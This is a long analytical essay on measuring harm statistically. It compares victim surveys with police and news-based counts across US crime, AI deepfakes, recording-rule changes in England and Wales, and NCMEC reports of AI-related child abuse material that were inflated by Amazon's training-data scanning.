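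| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, all violence | 16.5 | 23.5 | up 42% |
| Survey, serious violence | 5.6 | 9.8 | up 75% |
| Survey, serious violence reported to police | 2.9 | 4.7 | up 62% |
| FBI, as first published | 3.87 | 3.81 | down 2% |
| Police-based estimates published in 2026 | 3.8 | 4.0 | up about 5% |

The survey's headline figure includes simple assault and the FBI's doesn't, but this difference doesn't explain the disagreement. Without simple assault, the survey's increase is 75% rather than 42%, which makes the disagreement larger.

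Victims reported a smaller share of serious violence to the police, 48% compared with 52% the year before. Rosenfeld and Lauritsen suggest that slower police response times or declining trust may have discouraged them. But the drop in reporting is too small to explain the gap between the survey and the police figures, since the number of crimes that victims say they reported to the police still rose by 62%.

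The decomposition gives a "share recorded" (the police rate divided by the survey's rate of reported crime) of about 131% in 2021 and 85% in 2022. Police can't record 131% of the crimes that people report to them, and their recording is unlikely to have worsened so much in a year. Because the share recorded is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, it also includes sampling error and every difference in population, timing and coverage between the two sources. The same errors affect the estimate for 1973 to 1995, but the change over that period was much larger, and homicide figures provided an independent check.

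Timing explains part of the gap. The survey assigns crimes to the year of the interview, so an assault in November 2021 that the victim described in February 2022 counts toward 2022. Lauritsen and Lopez found that violence rose in the second half of 2021. Counting crimes by when they happened raises the 2021 rate of serious violence by about 30%, from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000 residents. If the 2022 rate stayed the same, this would cut the 75% increase to about 35%. That estimate is rough because counting by date would also change the 2022 rate.

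Sampling error makes the size of the rise uncertain, but it can't easily explain the rise. The 95% confidence intervals for serious violence, 5.0 to 6.2 in 2021 and 8.7 to 10.9 in 2022, are far apart. Other possible causes are changes to interviewing during the pandemic and different trends among people outside the survey's sample. The FBI's coverage also dropped in 2021, which made its figure for that year a less reliable starting point.

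The FBI's reported fall in violent crime did not last either, because the bureau later revised its data. The revision turned a 2.1% fall in 2022 into a 4.5% rise, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI quietly revises crime statistics and reveals rise in violent crime* (2024). RealClearInvestigations (2024) found that the revised data had 80,029 more violent crimes in 2022 than in 2021. Lauritsen and Lopez criticize the FBI for not explaining what it changed or why. Homicide is a less useful check for this period because the FBI's first figures showed a 7% fall in the murder rate, but the revised data had 1,699 more murders in 2022 than in 2021.

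Both sources now show an increase, but they still disagree about its size. The survey's increase looks smaller over a longer period, because its rate of serious violence was already 8.6 in 2018. The rate fell to 5.6 in 2020 and 2021, so much of the later rise to 9.8 was a recovery from two unusually low years.

From 2015 through 2024, the survey's rate of serious violence reported to police ranged from 2.8 to 5.3 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, while the police-based rate stayed between 3.7 and 4.0 per 1,000 residents. The ten-year averages were close, at 3.9 for the survey and 3.8 for the police. If we recalculate the survey's average for residents of all ages, it drops to about 3.3, and some of the gap between that and the police average comes from victims the survey doesn't cover. So the survey is a better check on police figures over a decade than over a single year.

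## Deepfakes: news counts against surveys of victims

Deepfakes are images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered to depict a real person. As with American crime, there are both counts of reported events and surveys of victims, though the surveys are new. The news counts rise steeply from 2023. The surveys suggest that deepfakes harm far more people than the news counts include, but their published results don't yet show whether the number of victims is growing.

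### The news record

Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 through September 2025. The rate was about one every five months until mid-2020, 6.7 a month from January 2023 through January 2025, and 13.2 a month over the next eight months.

These figures will keep growing. Atherton's list of additions from November 2025 through January 2026 includes at least 19 entries that, judging by their titles, are deepfake cases from before October 2025, including one about the 2020 Delhi election. Those 19 alone would raise the total of 296 by about 6%. Abraham and colleagues correct for late entries only in the last four months of their series, and 13 of the 19 cases predate those months.

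### Adjusting for publicity and tools

Publicity and better tools could both raise the count, so Abraham and colleagues tried to remove their effects:

1. *Exposure.* Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, they added up the stars that users had given eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star works like a bookmark. Each one loses half its weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.
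2. *Publicity.* They measured it by the number of Google searches for "deepfake".
3. *Prediction.* A regression model predicts each month's incidents from the stars, the searches and a smooth curve over time.
4. *Comparison.* They took the gap between actual and predicted incidents, on a logarithmic scale, and searched it for changepoints.

The gap shifts upward in March 2022, ten months before the surge in the raw count. The face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion can't have caused the shift, because they came out 14 and 17 months after it. Roop's GitHub page dates from May 28, 2023, and FaceFusion's from August 17, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software. Abraham and colleagues say the shift coincided with the programs' release, but in their appendix they describe Roop as the trigger for an explosion in 2023.

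The date of the shift also depends on the settings:

| Analysis | Main upward shift |
|---|---|
| Main result (24-month half-life for stars) | March 2022 |
| Lower penalty, which allows more changepoints | January 2023 |
| Half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Check with a 24-month half-life | September 2021 |

The last row is puzzling because that check uses the same half-life and penalty as the main result. All four versions show low values early and higher values later, but their dates for the change span 16 months.

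A more basic problem is that the adjusted figure doesn't measure harm per use. The prediction includes a curve that can bend upward over time, so the gap shows only whether incidents were above or below that curve. If harm per use rose smoothly, the curve would rise with it and the gap would barely change. From February through September 2025, incidents were more than 60 times as frequent as in 2017 to mid-2020, yet the adjusted figure was close to its historical average in both periods. Abraham and colleagues attribute the low recent value to the growth in stars and leave open whether risk has returned to normal.

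GitHub stars are also a poor measure of use. They reflect interest among people who browse code, and they leave out commercial services. Atherton's list includes sexualized images that the chatbot Grok posted in public replies on X, and school cases in which students reportedly used phone apps. If users are moving from GitHub programs to apps and chatbots, the stars understate the growth in use and make harm per use look higher than it is.

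Abraham and colleagues also use the adjusted figure to judge policies. They report that risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, and take this as evidence that action by platforms can work. But at the average rates for that period, the six months they compared would have contained only one or two incidents, which is far too few to show an effect, even if the fall was statistically significant.

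The raw numbers clearly surged in 2023, and easier tools plausibly caused much of the increase. But the adjusted series doesn't establish whether harm per use rose, or when.

### How a blog post became a study

Atherton's roundup, published on February 2, 2026, included the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as a sign of how much the public wants such judgments and of the responsibility to get them right.

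The post describes three months of additions to a database. Judging by their titles, about a quarter are scams that use a faked face or voice. Five of the additions involve fake versions of Elon Musk. Atherton calls impersonation for profit the largest group in this roundup, as in earlier ones, which shows that such scams are common in the database but not that they are increasing. The post doesn't estimate how much deepfake fraud there is or how fast it is growing.

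One entry covers fake investment ads that reportedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 people in Sweden. Deepfake fraud may well be an industry, but showing that it is growing would require repeated surveys of victims or bank records.

### What surveys have found

Researchers have asked people about deepfakes in very different ways. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes an early survey that Flynn and colleagues ran in 2019. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives results from household surveys of children. Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, described its survey of teenagers and young adults in PBS's *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images*. An Australian study, *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), covers abuse with and without AI.

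| Sample | What counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,109 people aged 16–64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, 2019 | Someone made, shared or threatened to share deepfake or digitally altered images of them | 14.1% |
| About 1,000 internet-using children aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Someone turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year | Up to 1 in 25, depending on the country |
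| About 1,200 people aged 13–20 | They know someone affected by deepfake nudes | 1 in 8 |
| 1,894 Australians aged 16–18, early 2026 | They or a close friend experienced online sexual victimization involving AI before turning 18 | At least 1 in 25 |

The highest figure, 14.1%, is from 2019, when the AI Incident Database had about one deepfake incident every five months. "Digitally altered" covers ordinary photo editing, which probably explains most of that figure. Comparing it with UNICEF's 4% would wrongly suggest that deepfake abuse had fallen sharply. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, warns against comparing results with different definitions and periods. Almost a quarter of its respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, but this includes abuse with real images.

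Questions about friends produce higher figures than questions about oneself, because many people may know the same victim. If 1% of young people are victims and each person would hear about it if it happened to any of 13 acquaintances, about 12% would know a victim (1 − 0.99¹³). The Australian result also includes close friends, according to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on an Australian politician's website. It therefore isn't equivalent to UNICEF's 1 in 25, which covers only the children themselves and only one year.

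UNICEF's surveys are probably the best evidence on children, because they use nationally representative samples and ask about a fixed period. But at a rate of 1 in 25, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 40 affected children. Even with a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way.

UNICEF combined the national rates with population figures and estimates of internet use to reach a total of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries. In September 2026 it published an estimate of 1.1 million for nine countries. The lower total isn't evidence of a fall, since it covers fewer countries. According to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social media*, the first round of the project, in 2020 and 2021, had no questions about AI imagery. It also covered 12 countries that weren't in the second round,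 so even the questions that both rounds share can't show a trend within any one country.

The totals do show how little reaches the news. The AI Incident Database listed 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds worldwide over more than eight years. A single entry on Atherton's list covers a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, where someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors. But even if all 296 incidents had 400 victims each, the total would be about 118,000 people, or about a tenth of UNICEF's estimate for one year in 11 countries.

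Thorn also runs a yearly survey of American children, which could eventually provide a trend. For *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), it surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. Under Thorn's usual definition, 34% of teenagers had had an online sexual interaction. The figure was 45% when the definition also included deepfake nudes, sexual extortion and the making or sharing of nude images. Comparing that 45% with an earlier year's figure under the usual definition could suggest a jump, although Thorn says that sexual messages and requests for nudes have become less common. The summary gives no separate figure for deepfakes.

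For adults, researchers could start by repeating an existing survey. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual deepfakes, cites a survey by Umbach and colleagues (2024) on how common such images are in ten countries. If researchers asked new samples in those countries the same questions, any change between the two surveys would be easier to interpret than any comparison in the table above.

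Surveys could also help measure voice-clone fraud. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to it by combining census data on age with survey data on who encounters scams. For AI harm in general, Stanford HAI reports two waves of a business survey, but the survey doesn't cover the public's own experiences.

### False answers and small samples

Harms that affect few people are hard to measure even with a good sample. Suppose 10,000 people answer a question about something that happened to 1% of them. All 100 victims say yes. So do 1% of the other 9,900, by mistake, perhaps because they misread the question or blamed AI for a photo that someone edited by hand. The survey then gets 199 yes answers and shows a prevalence of about 2%, twice the true figure:

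measured prevalence = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199

For a common harm, the same error rate would hardly matter. With a true prevalence of 30%, the survey would show 30.7%.

Mistaken answers can also hide a trend or create a false one. If 1% of non-victims wrongly say yes, a doubling of the true prevalence from 1% to 2% appears in the survey as a 50% increase, from about 2% to 3%. The survey would show the same rise if the true prevalence stayed at 1% but the share of non-victims who wrongly say yes doubled to 2%, which could happen after a year of headlines about deepfakes. Publicity can therefore distort surveys as well as news counts, though researchers can limit the distortion in surveys by testing the questions.

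Chance is a separate problem. Suppose researchers want an 80% probability of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people they need in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. With 1,000 people in each wave, about the size of Thorn's yearly survey, the chance of detecting the same rise is about 30%. The measured rate would have to more than double, from 2% to about 4.2%, for a survey of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

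Detecting smaller increases takes far more people. Suppose true prevalence rises from 1% to 1.5%, a 50% increase similar to a year's growth in the AI Incident Database. If 1% of non-victims still answer wrongly, each survey wave needs about 14,000 people. Surveys that interview several people in the same household or neighborhood need even more, because their answers tend to be alike.

A new survey on that scale would be expensive, so adding questions to an existing one may be more practical. If 1% of the people in the US crime victimization survey's 2024 sample had experienced a particular AI harm, the sample would include about 1,100 victims.

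### What a standing survey would ask

A survey that tracks AI harm over many years should first describe events without using the word "AI". It could ask whether anyone had shared a sexual image that looked like the respondent but wasn't real, or whether the respondent had sent money after a call from an impostor. People can answer these questions without knowing what software was involved, and news about AI is less likely to influence their answers. The wording can also stay the same if the term "deepfake" goes out of fashion.

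The interviewer would then ask how AI was involved and how the person knows. A victim may have seen the app on a classmate's phone, been told by the police, or guessed from an odd-looking hand. Analysts could publish a lower figure for cases with some confirmation and a higher one that includes suspicions. The same uncertainty exists in the AI Incident Database, where the word "purported" is applied to deepfakes in many titles.

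Finally, the survey should ask whether the victim reported the event and to whom, with separate answers for the police, a platform, a bank, a school, a helpline and a journalist. Researchers could then estimate the first part of p, the share of events that victims report. The answers about journalists would help show how much harm a news-based database could ever record.

UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) finds that children reported fewer than 1% of cases of online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than four in ten. These figures cover all online sexual abuse, not only deepfakes. If the share reported rose from 0.5% to 1%, official reports would double with no change in the amount of abuse.

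Children who stayed silent most often said they didn't know where to go or whom to tell. A well-publicized helpline could therefore sharply increase reports. A UK service that helps children remove sexual images received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. A survey asking children whether they had used the service would help show how much of the increase came from greater awareness of it.

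### Harms that victims can't report

Some people know that they were harmed but not that AI played a part. A man who sends money to a caller who sounds like his daughter may never learn whether the voice was cloned with AI or imitated by a person. A survey would count the fraud but couldn't reliably show whether it involved AI.

Other victims don't know that anything happened. Someone may make a sexual deepfake of a colleague and share it in a private group the colleague never sees. A hiring model may reject a qualified applicant, who assumes that somebody else was better. Atherton's list includes an AI résumé-screening error that allegedly sent inexperienced US immigration recruits to inadequate training. It also includes a browser extension that reportedly collected and sold users' private chatbot conversations. Few of the people affected would have had reason to mention either incident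 in a survey.

Surveying more people wouldn't uncover these cases. Researchers would need evidence from the system itself, such as the results of testing a hiring model with matched applications, or from whoever misused it, such as images on a seized phone. For suicides after conversations with a chatbot, investigators have to rely on chat logs, families and coroners.

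## England and Wales: when the police changed how they record crime

Police statistics can omit crimes that victims report, because the police don't always record them. In April 2002, all police forces in England and Wales adopted a rule that made them record more of the crimes victims reported. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, estimated that the rule alone raised recorded crime by 10% in the following year, and recorded violence by 23%. Recording later became laxer and then stricter again, which lowered the police figures and then raised them.

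### The 2002 rule

Before 2002, many police forces recorded a crime only once officers were satisfied that it had happened. The National Crime Recording Standard required them to accept the victim's account unless they had evidence against it. An officer could no longer leave out a reported phone theft merely because he or she suspected that the phone had been lost.

Police chiefs expected the count to rise, possibly from 5.2 million crimes to 5.9 million, according to IFSEC Global, a security trade publication. *Crime in England and Wales* (Simmons and Dodd, 2003) gives a total of just under 5.9 million for 2002/03, up 7% on the year before.

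To find out how much of that rise came from the rule, the Home Office used the incident logs that police forces keep alongside their crime records. A call about a break-in should appear in the incident log even if nobody records a burglary. In a companion study, Simmons, Legg and Hosking measured how the ratio of recorded crimes to crime-related incidents changed. A minister described this method to Parliament (Hansard, 2003).

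Suppose a force logs 1,000 incidents and records 500 crimes under the old rule, then logs 1,100 incidents and records 605 crimes under the new one. Recorded crime rises by 21%. The number of crimes recorded per incident rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so the rule accounts for a 10% increase and the growth in incidents for another 10% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

The effect varied widely by offence:

| Offence | Estimated effect of the rule | Change from 2001/02, as recorded | Change after adjustment |
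|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded crime | +10% | +7% | −3% |
| Violence against the person | +23% | +28% | +5% |
| Theft | +9% | +4% | −4% |
| Criminal damage | +9% | +4% | −4% |
| Domestic burglary | +3% | +2% | −2% |
| Robbery | +3% | −11% | −14% |

The adjustment turned a 7% rise in crime into a 3% fall. The national crime survey, then called the British Crime Survey, supports the adjusted figure because it showed a 2% fall in overall crime. The rule made little difference to burglary, partly because police already recorded nearly all reported burglaries in which something was stolen. Officers had more room for judgment about whether to record a scuffle outside a pub.

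The method works only if forces log incidents consistently. If officers also started logging more minor incidents after April 2002, the ratio would understate the rule's effect. The Home Office didn't estimate an effect for sexual offences, fraud or drug crimes, because some forces couldn't separate the relevant incidents, the numbers were too small, or the incident logs were too unreliable.

### Splicing the series

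Statisticians call it splicing when they join two parts of a series across a change of rule. Suppose a force records 100 events under its old rule and would have recorded 120 in the same year under the new one. The next year it records 132 under the new rule. Dividing by the old count gives an apparent rise of 32%, but the like-for-like rise is only 10%:

132 / 120 = 1.10

Recorded crime in London rose by 2% in 2002/03, but the new recording standard had inflated the count by 12%, according to Hansard (2004). Under the old rules, recorded crime would have fallen by about 9% (1.02 / 1.12 = 0.91).

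The safest way to get the 120 is to count the same year under both the old and new rules. The Home Office did this when it revised its counting rules and added new offences in April 1998. Simmons and Dodd's tables give two totals for 1998/99, one under each set of rules. A minister told Parliament that the 1998 changes raised recorded crime by an estimated 14% (Hansard, 2004). The adjustment for 2002 relied on the incident ratio instead.

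Splicing the old and new counts gives a false trend when police forces adopt a rule at different times. Suppose a new rule raises counts by 20%, and forces with half the country's crime adopt it a year early. If the old rule would have counted 100 crimes that year, the recorded count is 110. The next year, crime stays the same but every force follows the new rule, so the count is 120. An analyst who thinks the rule began in the second year divides 120 by 1.2, gets 100, and wrongly reports a 9% fall from 110.

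Something like this may have affected the official figures. Some forces adopted the standard before April 2002, and Simmons and Dodd acknowledge that the 10% is therefore a cumulative effect over two years. Yet the published 3% fall matches 1.07 divided by 1.10, which appears to compare an adjusted 2002/03 total with an unadjusted 2001/02 total. If early adopters had already raised the 2001/02 total by 3%, crime didn't fall.

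Slow adoption causes the opposite error. Simmons and Dodd warned that the effect on recorded violence might not be complete by the end of the first year. But according to Hansard (2003), the government made no further adjustment because it judged the effect complete for the main crimes covered by its targets. Any further improvement in recording violence would have looked like a rise in violence.

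Using a single factor to adjust total crime can also give the wrong result when the mix of crimes changes. The rule raised recorded violence more than recorded burglary, so its average effect grows if violence grows faster than burglary. Analysts should therefore join the old and new series for each offence separately before adding them up.

Even a good splice removes only the jump at the break. Hansard's *Recorded crime* reports that total recorded crime was broadly unchanged between 1997/98 and 2002/03 after adjusting for the 1998 and 2002 changes. Without that adjustment, it would have risen by about 25% (1.14 × 1.10 = 1.25). The survey showed a 25% fall between 1997 and 2002/03. Victims reported a stable share of crimes to the police over those years, so changes in reporting don't explain why the spliced series stayed flat while the survey estimate fell. The two sources cover different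 crimes, but police were probably also recording a growing share of reports for reasons unrelated to either rule change.

### How recording slackened after 2004

Statisticians can also use the survey to track how well police record crime. As in the United States, they divide the number of recorded crimes by the number that victims say they reported. According to *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015), an article by the Police Foundation, a think tank, this share was between 50% and 60% in the 1980s and 1990s, peaked at just over 90% in 2003/04, and then gradually fell to around 70%.

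The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) notes that the crimes included in this comparison changed slightly over the years. The survey also adds sampling error, but the swings are too large to dismiss. A drop from 90% to 70% would cut recorded crime by 22% even if victims reported just as many crimes. The police figures therefore probably understated the fall in crime before 2004 and exaggerated it in the decade after.

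The rule stayed in force throughout, so compliance must have weakened. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that people had been raising concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. Forces were also under pressure to meet targets for cutting crime, which gave them a reason not to record it. Serving and former officers told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014).

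Hallam (2003) warned in *The Emperor's New Clothes* that the new standard brought much more bureaucracy and auditing for what might be only a modest gain in reliability. The later decline partly supports that view, since the standard alone didn't keep recording consistent. But recording slackened after regular audits had lapsed, which suggests the auditing was worth having.

In January 2014, the Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" designation, an official mark of quality, from police recorded crime, but the survey kept its own. The Authority's objection, quoted in Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*, was that the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the police figures, didn't know enough about the quality of the data to assure users or warn them properly. The Authority had not established how wrong the figures were. It set 16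 requirements for regaining the designation, according to Pullinger (2015), in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*.

### The 2014 audit

The police inspectorate then checked how often forces failed to record crimes. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) describes an inspection of all 43 forces that worked as follows:

1. Inspectors visited each force to find out how reports of crime reach it, such as through a call center or a specialist unit.
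2. Each force handed over a year of incident records, and where relevant its directly recorded crimes. HMIC drew a sample of 6,880 reported crimes.
3. Auditors decided whether the rules required a crime record for each report, then checked whether one existed, whether it had the right classification, and how long it had taken.
4. The national crime registrar, an expert on the rules, rechecked some of the auditors' decisions. Advisers reviewed cases in which a force disagreed.

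HMIC found that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or over 800,000 a year by its estimate. The figure was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence against the person. Police also canceled some crime records, and 664 of the 3,246 cancellations HMIC reviewed were wrong. They put 96% of the records in the right category.

Inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation but found relatively little hard evidence of it. They blamed recording errors mainly on poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, though several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted recording in the past. The reason for the errors matters less for the statistics than whether the error rate stays constant.

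The sample was large enough for a national estimate but not for reliable comparisons between forces. HMIC could audit the routes that brought in 92% of recorded crimes, but nobody knows what share of *reported* crimes came through them. If a woman tells a patrol officer about an assault and the officer writes nothing down, auditors can't sample her report. Missing such reports may be one reason the audit put recording at 81% when the survey comparison suggested around 70%.

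The audit also does not cover victims who never contact the police. The survey's estimate of sexual offences was ten times the number in police records, according to Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?*. Even if police had recorded every offence reported to them, most sexual offences would still have been missing from their records.

### When better recording looks like more crime

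Recorded crime was likely to rise once forces began to fix these failures. The UK government had said so while the inspection was still under way, adding that it would welcome an increase caused by better recording and that such an increase wouldn't mean crime was rising. In October 2016, the National Police Chiefs' Council (2016) reported a 7% rise in recorded crime, including violence without injury and sexual offences. The estimate of crime from the survey, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales, remained at its lowest level since the survey began in 1981. The police chiefs attributed the rises to better recording and to more victims coming forward.

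Repeated audits make it possible to estimate how much recording contributed. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, which the renamed inspectorate published in August 2025, gives the share of reported crime that police recorded in each round:

| Audit | All crime, excluding fraud | Violence | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
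| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

Police recorded 66.9% of the violence reported to them in 2014 and 90.0% in 2021–22, so recorded violence would have risen by about 35% even if victims had reported the same number of attacks. By the same calculation, recorded sexual offences would have risen by about 30% and all recorded crime by about 15%. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* gives the 2014 figure for all crime a margin of two percentage points either way, so the rise for all crime could be anywhere from 13% to 18%.

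HMICFRS also checked for false entries (f in the equation). Of 16,257 recorded crimes in its 2021–25 audits, 379 (2.3%) should not have been recorded. Some were duplicates, and others described events that weren't crimes, such as accidental damage. Over-recording often happened in forces that were trying hard to improve.

The inspectorate could use both error rates to estimate the number of reported crimes from the number recorded. Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. Subtracting 2.3% leaves about 5.19 million genuine records. If these are 94.8% of what police should have recorded, the full number is about 5.47 million, and some 285,000 crimes are missing. This calculation isn't yet possible for any AI incident database, because nobody has audited one in the same way.

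The audits also have a series break, because in May 2023 the Home Office changed how police should record stalking, harassment and controlling behavior. If a victim reports one of these along with another crime by the same person, police should now record only one of the two, usually the stalking or harassment. Forces had often failed to record one of the crimes in such cases, so the change made their recording of violence look better under the inspectorate's standard calculation.

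HMICFRS warns that it can't directly compare percentages from 2023 onward with earlier ones, but its headline gain of 14.3 percentage points for all crime since 2014 relies on that comparison. It believes most of the recent improvement is real. That is plausible, since the share had already reached 92.9% before the change, but the last row of the table is weaker evidence of a trend than the others.

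Police forces still differ widely in the share of reported crime they record. In the 2021–25 audits, the best force recorded 98.1% and the worst 86.4%. If victims reported equal amounts of crime to both, the best force would appear to have 14% more crime.

The Office for Statistics Regulation hasn't restored the quality mark. In its May 2024 review, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, the regulator recognized significant progress by police forces but kept the figures as "official statistics" without accreditation. It considered weak Home Office oversight of data quality a significant risk and set out the improvements it wanted before reassessing the figures.

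### Warnings and outside checks

The Home Office's *Police recorded crime and outcomes open data tables user guide* says that figures from before and after the 2002/03 changes aren't directly comparable and that the effect varied by type of crime. The Home Office's earlier *Crime in England and Wales 2009/10* charts recorded crime in three separate segments, for the old counting rules, the new ones, and the period after the 2002 standard. Separating them helps readers avoid mistaking the jumps between segments for rises in crime.

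Warnings about police figures are more useful when they specify the offence. Simmons and Dodd considered the figures a good measure of trends in crimes that victims usually report. In 2002/03, victims reported 97% of vehicle thefts, largely because they needed to for insurance, but only 34% of common assaults. A change in either reporting or recording can therefore affect the figures for assault much more than those for vehicle theft.

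Homicide counts are another check, since police have little discretion about whether to record an obvious killing. If recorded assaults double while homicides stay flat, better recording becomes a more likely explanation. But homicide counts can mislead too. In 2002/03, recorded homicides rose by 18%, from 891 to 1,048, according to BBC News. The rise came from 172 victims of Harold Shipman, a doctor who had murdered patients over many years, because the police counted the deaths in the year they recorded them. Without these victims, the total was 876, slightly lower than the year before.

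Hospital records can serve the same purpose for serious injuries. A new police rule doesn't change how many people arrive at an emergency room with a knife wound, so police recording alone would not easily explain a rise in both sources. Hospital records leave out people who don't seek treatment, and they are of little help with threats or harassment, where police recording has changed a great deal. Hospital counts can also shift if a department closes or staff start asking every patient how an injury happened.

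Fatal robotaxi crashes are probably the nearest equivalent to homicide among AI incidents, but they are too rare to show much about a single year. They also can't serve as a check on chatbot or deepfake incidents, which are recorded through different channels.

### Running two rules side by side

The American crime survey ran its old and new questionnaires side by side. The editors of an AI incident database should likewise count incidents both ways whenever they change a definition, source or classifier, and publish both totals. When the AI Index switched databases, for example, it could have printed one year's count from both, so that readers could link the old figures to the new ones, at least roughly.

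The overlap should be long enough to cover the main types of harm, because each type needs its own factor. A new classifier might find 5% more car crashes but twice as many deepfakes. If volunteers or national editors adopt a new definition gradually, the overlap should last until they have all adopted it.

Relabeling old entries, as the OECD has done since it changed classifiers, is a partial substitute. It can remove entries that the new classifier would reject, but it can't recover events that the old one rejected. Recovering those requires keeping the rejected articles and running the new classifier on them too.

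Running both classifiers on only a sample takes less work, but the sample may need to be large. Suppose the old classifier accepts 100 of 400 news events and the new one accepts 120. If the new classifier accepts the same 100 plus 20 more, the linking factor is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.11 to 1.30. If it drops 40 of the original 100 and adds 60 others, the factor is still 1.2, but the interval widens to between 1.0 and 1.4. The two classifiers are then also measuring rather different things, and splicing their counts into one trend would hide that.

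Editors could audit their databases at the same time. A second person would take a random sample of submissions, judge whether each belongs in the database without seeing the first editor's decision, and check for duplicates. Repeating this every year with the same instructions would show whether the editors were becoming stricter or more lenient. The audit would miss events that nobody submitted, just as HMIC's missed crimes that nobody reported to the police.

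## Child abuse imagery: a surge that came from one company's scanning

A company that supplies most of the reports in a national total can shift that total as much as a new recording rule shifted police figures in England and Wales. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's reports made up about three-quarters of the increase. They came from checks of data it had gathered to train AI models. Amazon later concluded that 99.6% of its reports were false alarms. Reports from everyone else also grew, to roughly ten times the 2024 level, but two AI companies probably filed more than half of those.

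### What a report means

US companies must report suspected abuse material once they know about it. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what 15 technology firms and two nonprofits disclose, notes that the law doesn't require them to look for it. A company that never scans can obey the law and report almost nothing, so the recording probability p depends on which companies scan and how. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than 75% of all reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

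The reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick it in very different situations. A user may have made an abuse image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded a known image to a chatbot. Or the company may have found a known image in its training data.

Amazon's reports were all of this last kind, and they came about as follows:

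1. Amazon gathered images and videos from the public web to train its models.
2. Software computed a "hash" of each file, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compared it with the hashes of known abuse material.
3. If the two were similar enough, Amazon removed the file from the training data and reported it to NCMEC.

A correct match means that a known image of a real victim was on the web. The image's circulation harms the victim, but nobody used AI to make the image. Bloomberg uncovered the source of the reports in January 2026, in an article The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

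Most of the matches were wrong, because Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. Amazon made 1,098,047 reports from this scanning, according to its transparency report for 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671. Amazon says it scanned billions of files, so even with this many false alarms, the software wrongly flagged at most about one file in a thousand.

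In the equation, the retracted reports belong to f. The 4,376 confirmed reports describe real material, but they don't belong in a count of AI-made imagery either. These are Amazon's own findings. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, so it couldn't have checked them when they arrived.

The public misunderstood the figures for about six months. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the Times added a correction the next day saying that the figure also covered attempts to make such images, but the correction didn't mention training data. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence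 that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

### The trend without Amazon

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the yearly totals below. Pfefferkorn gives the figure for the first half of 2025 and Amazon's numbers from before the full-year count. Amazon opened its reporting channel for AI data in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

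| Period | AI-related reports | From Amazon's AI scanning | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | none | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 | 30,759 | about 36,000 |
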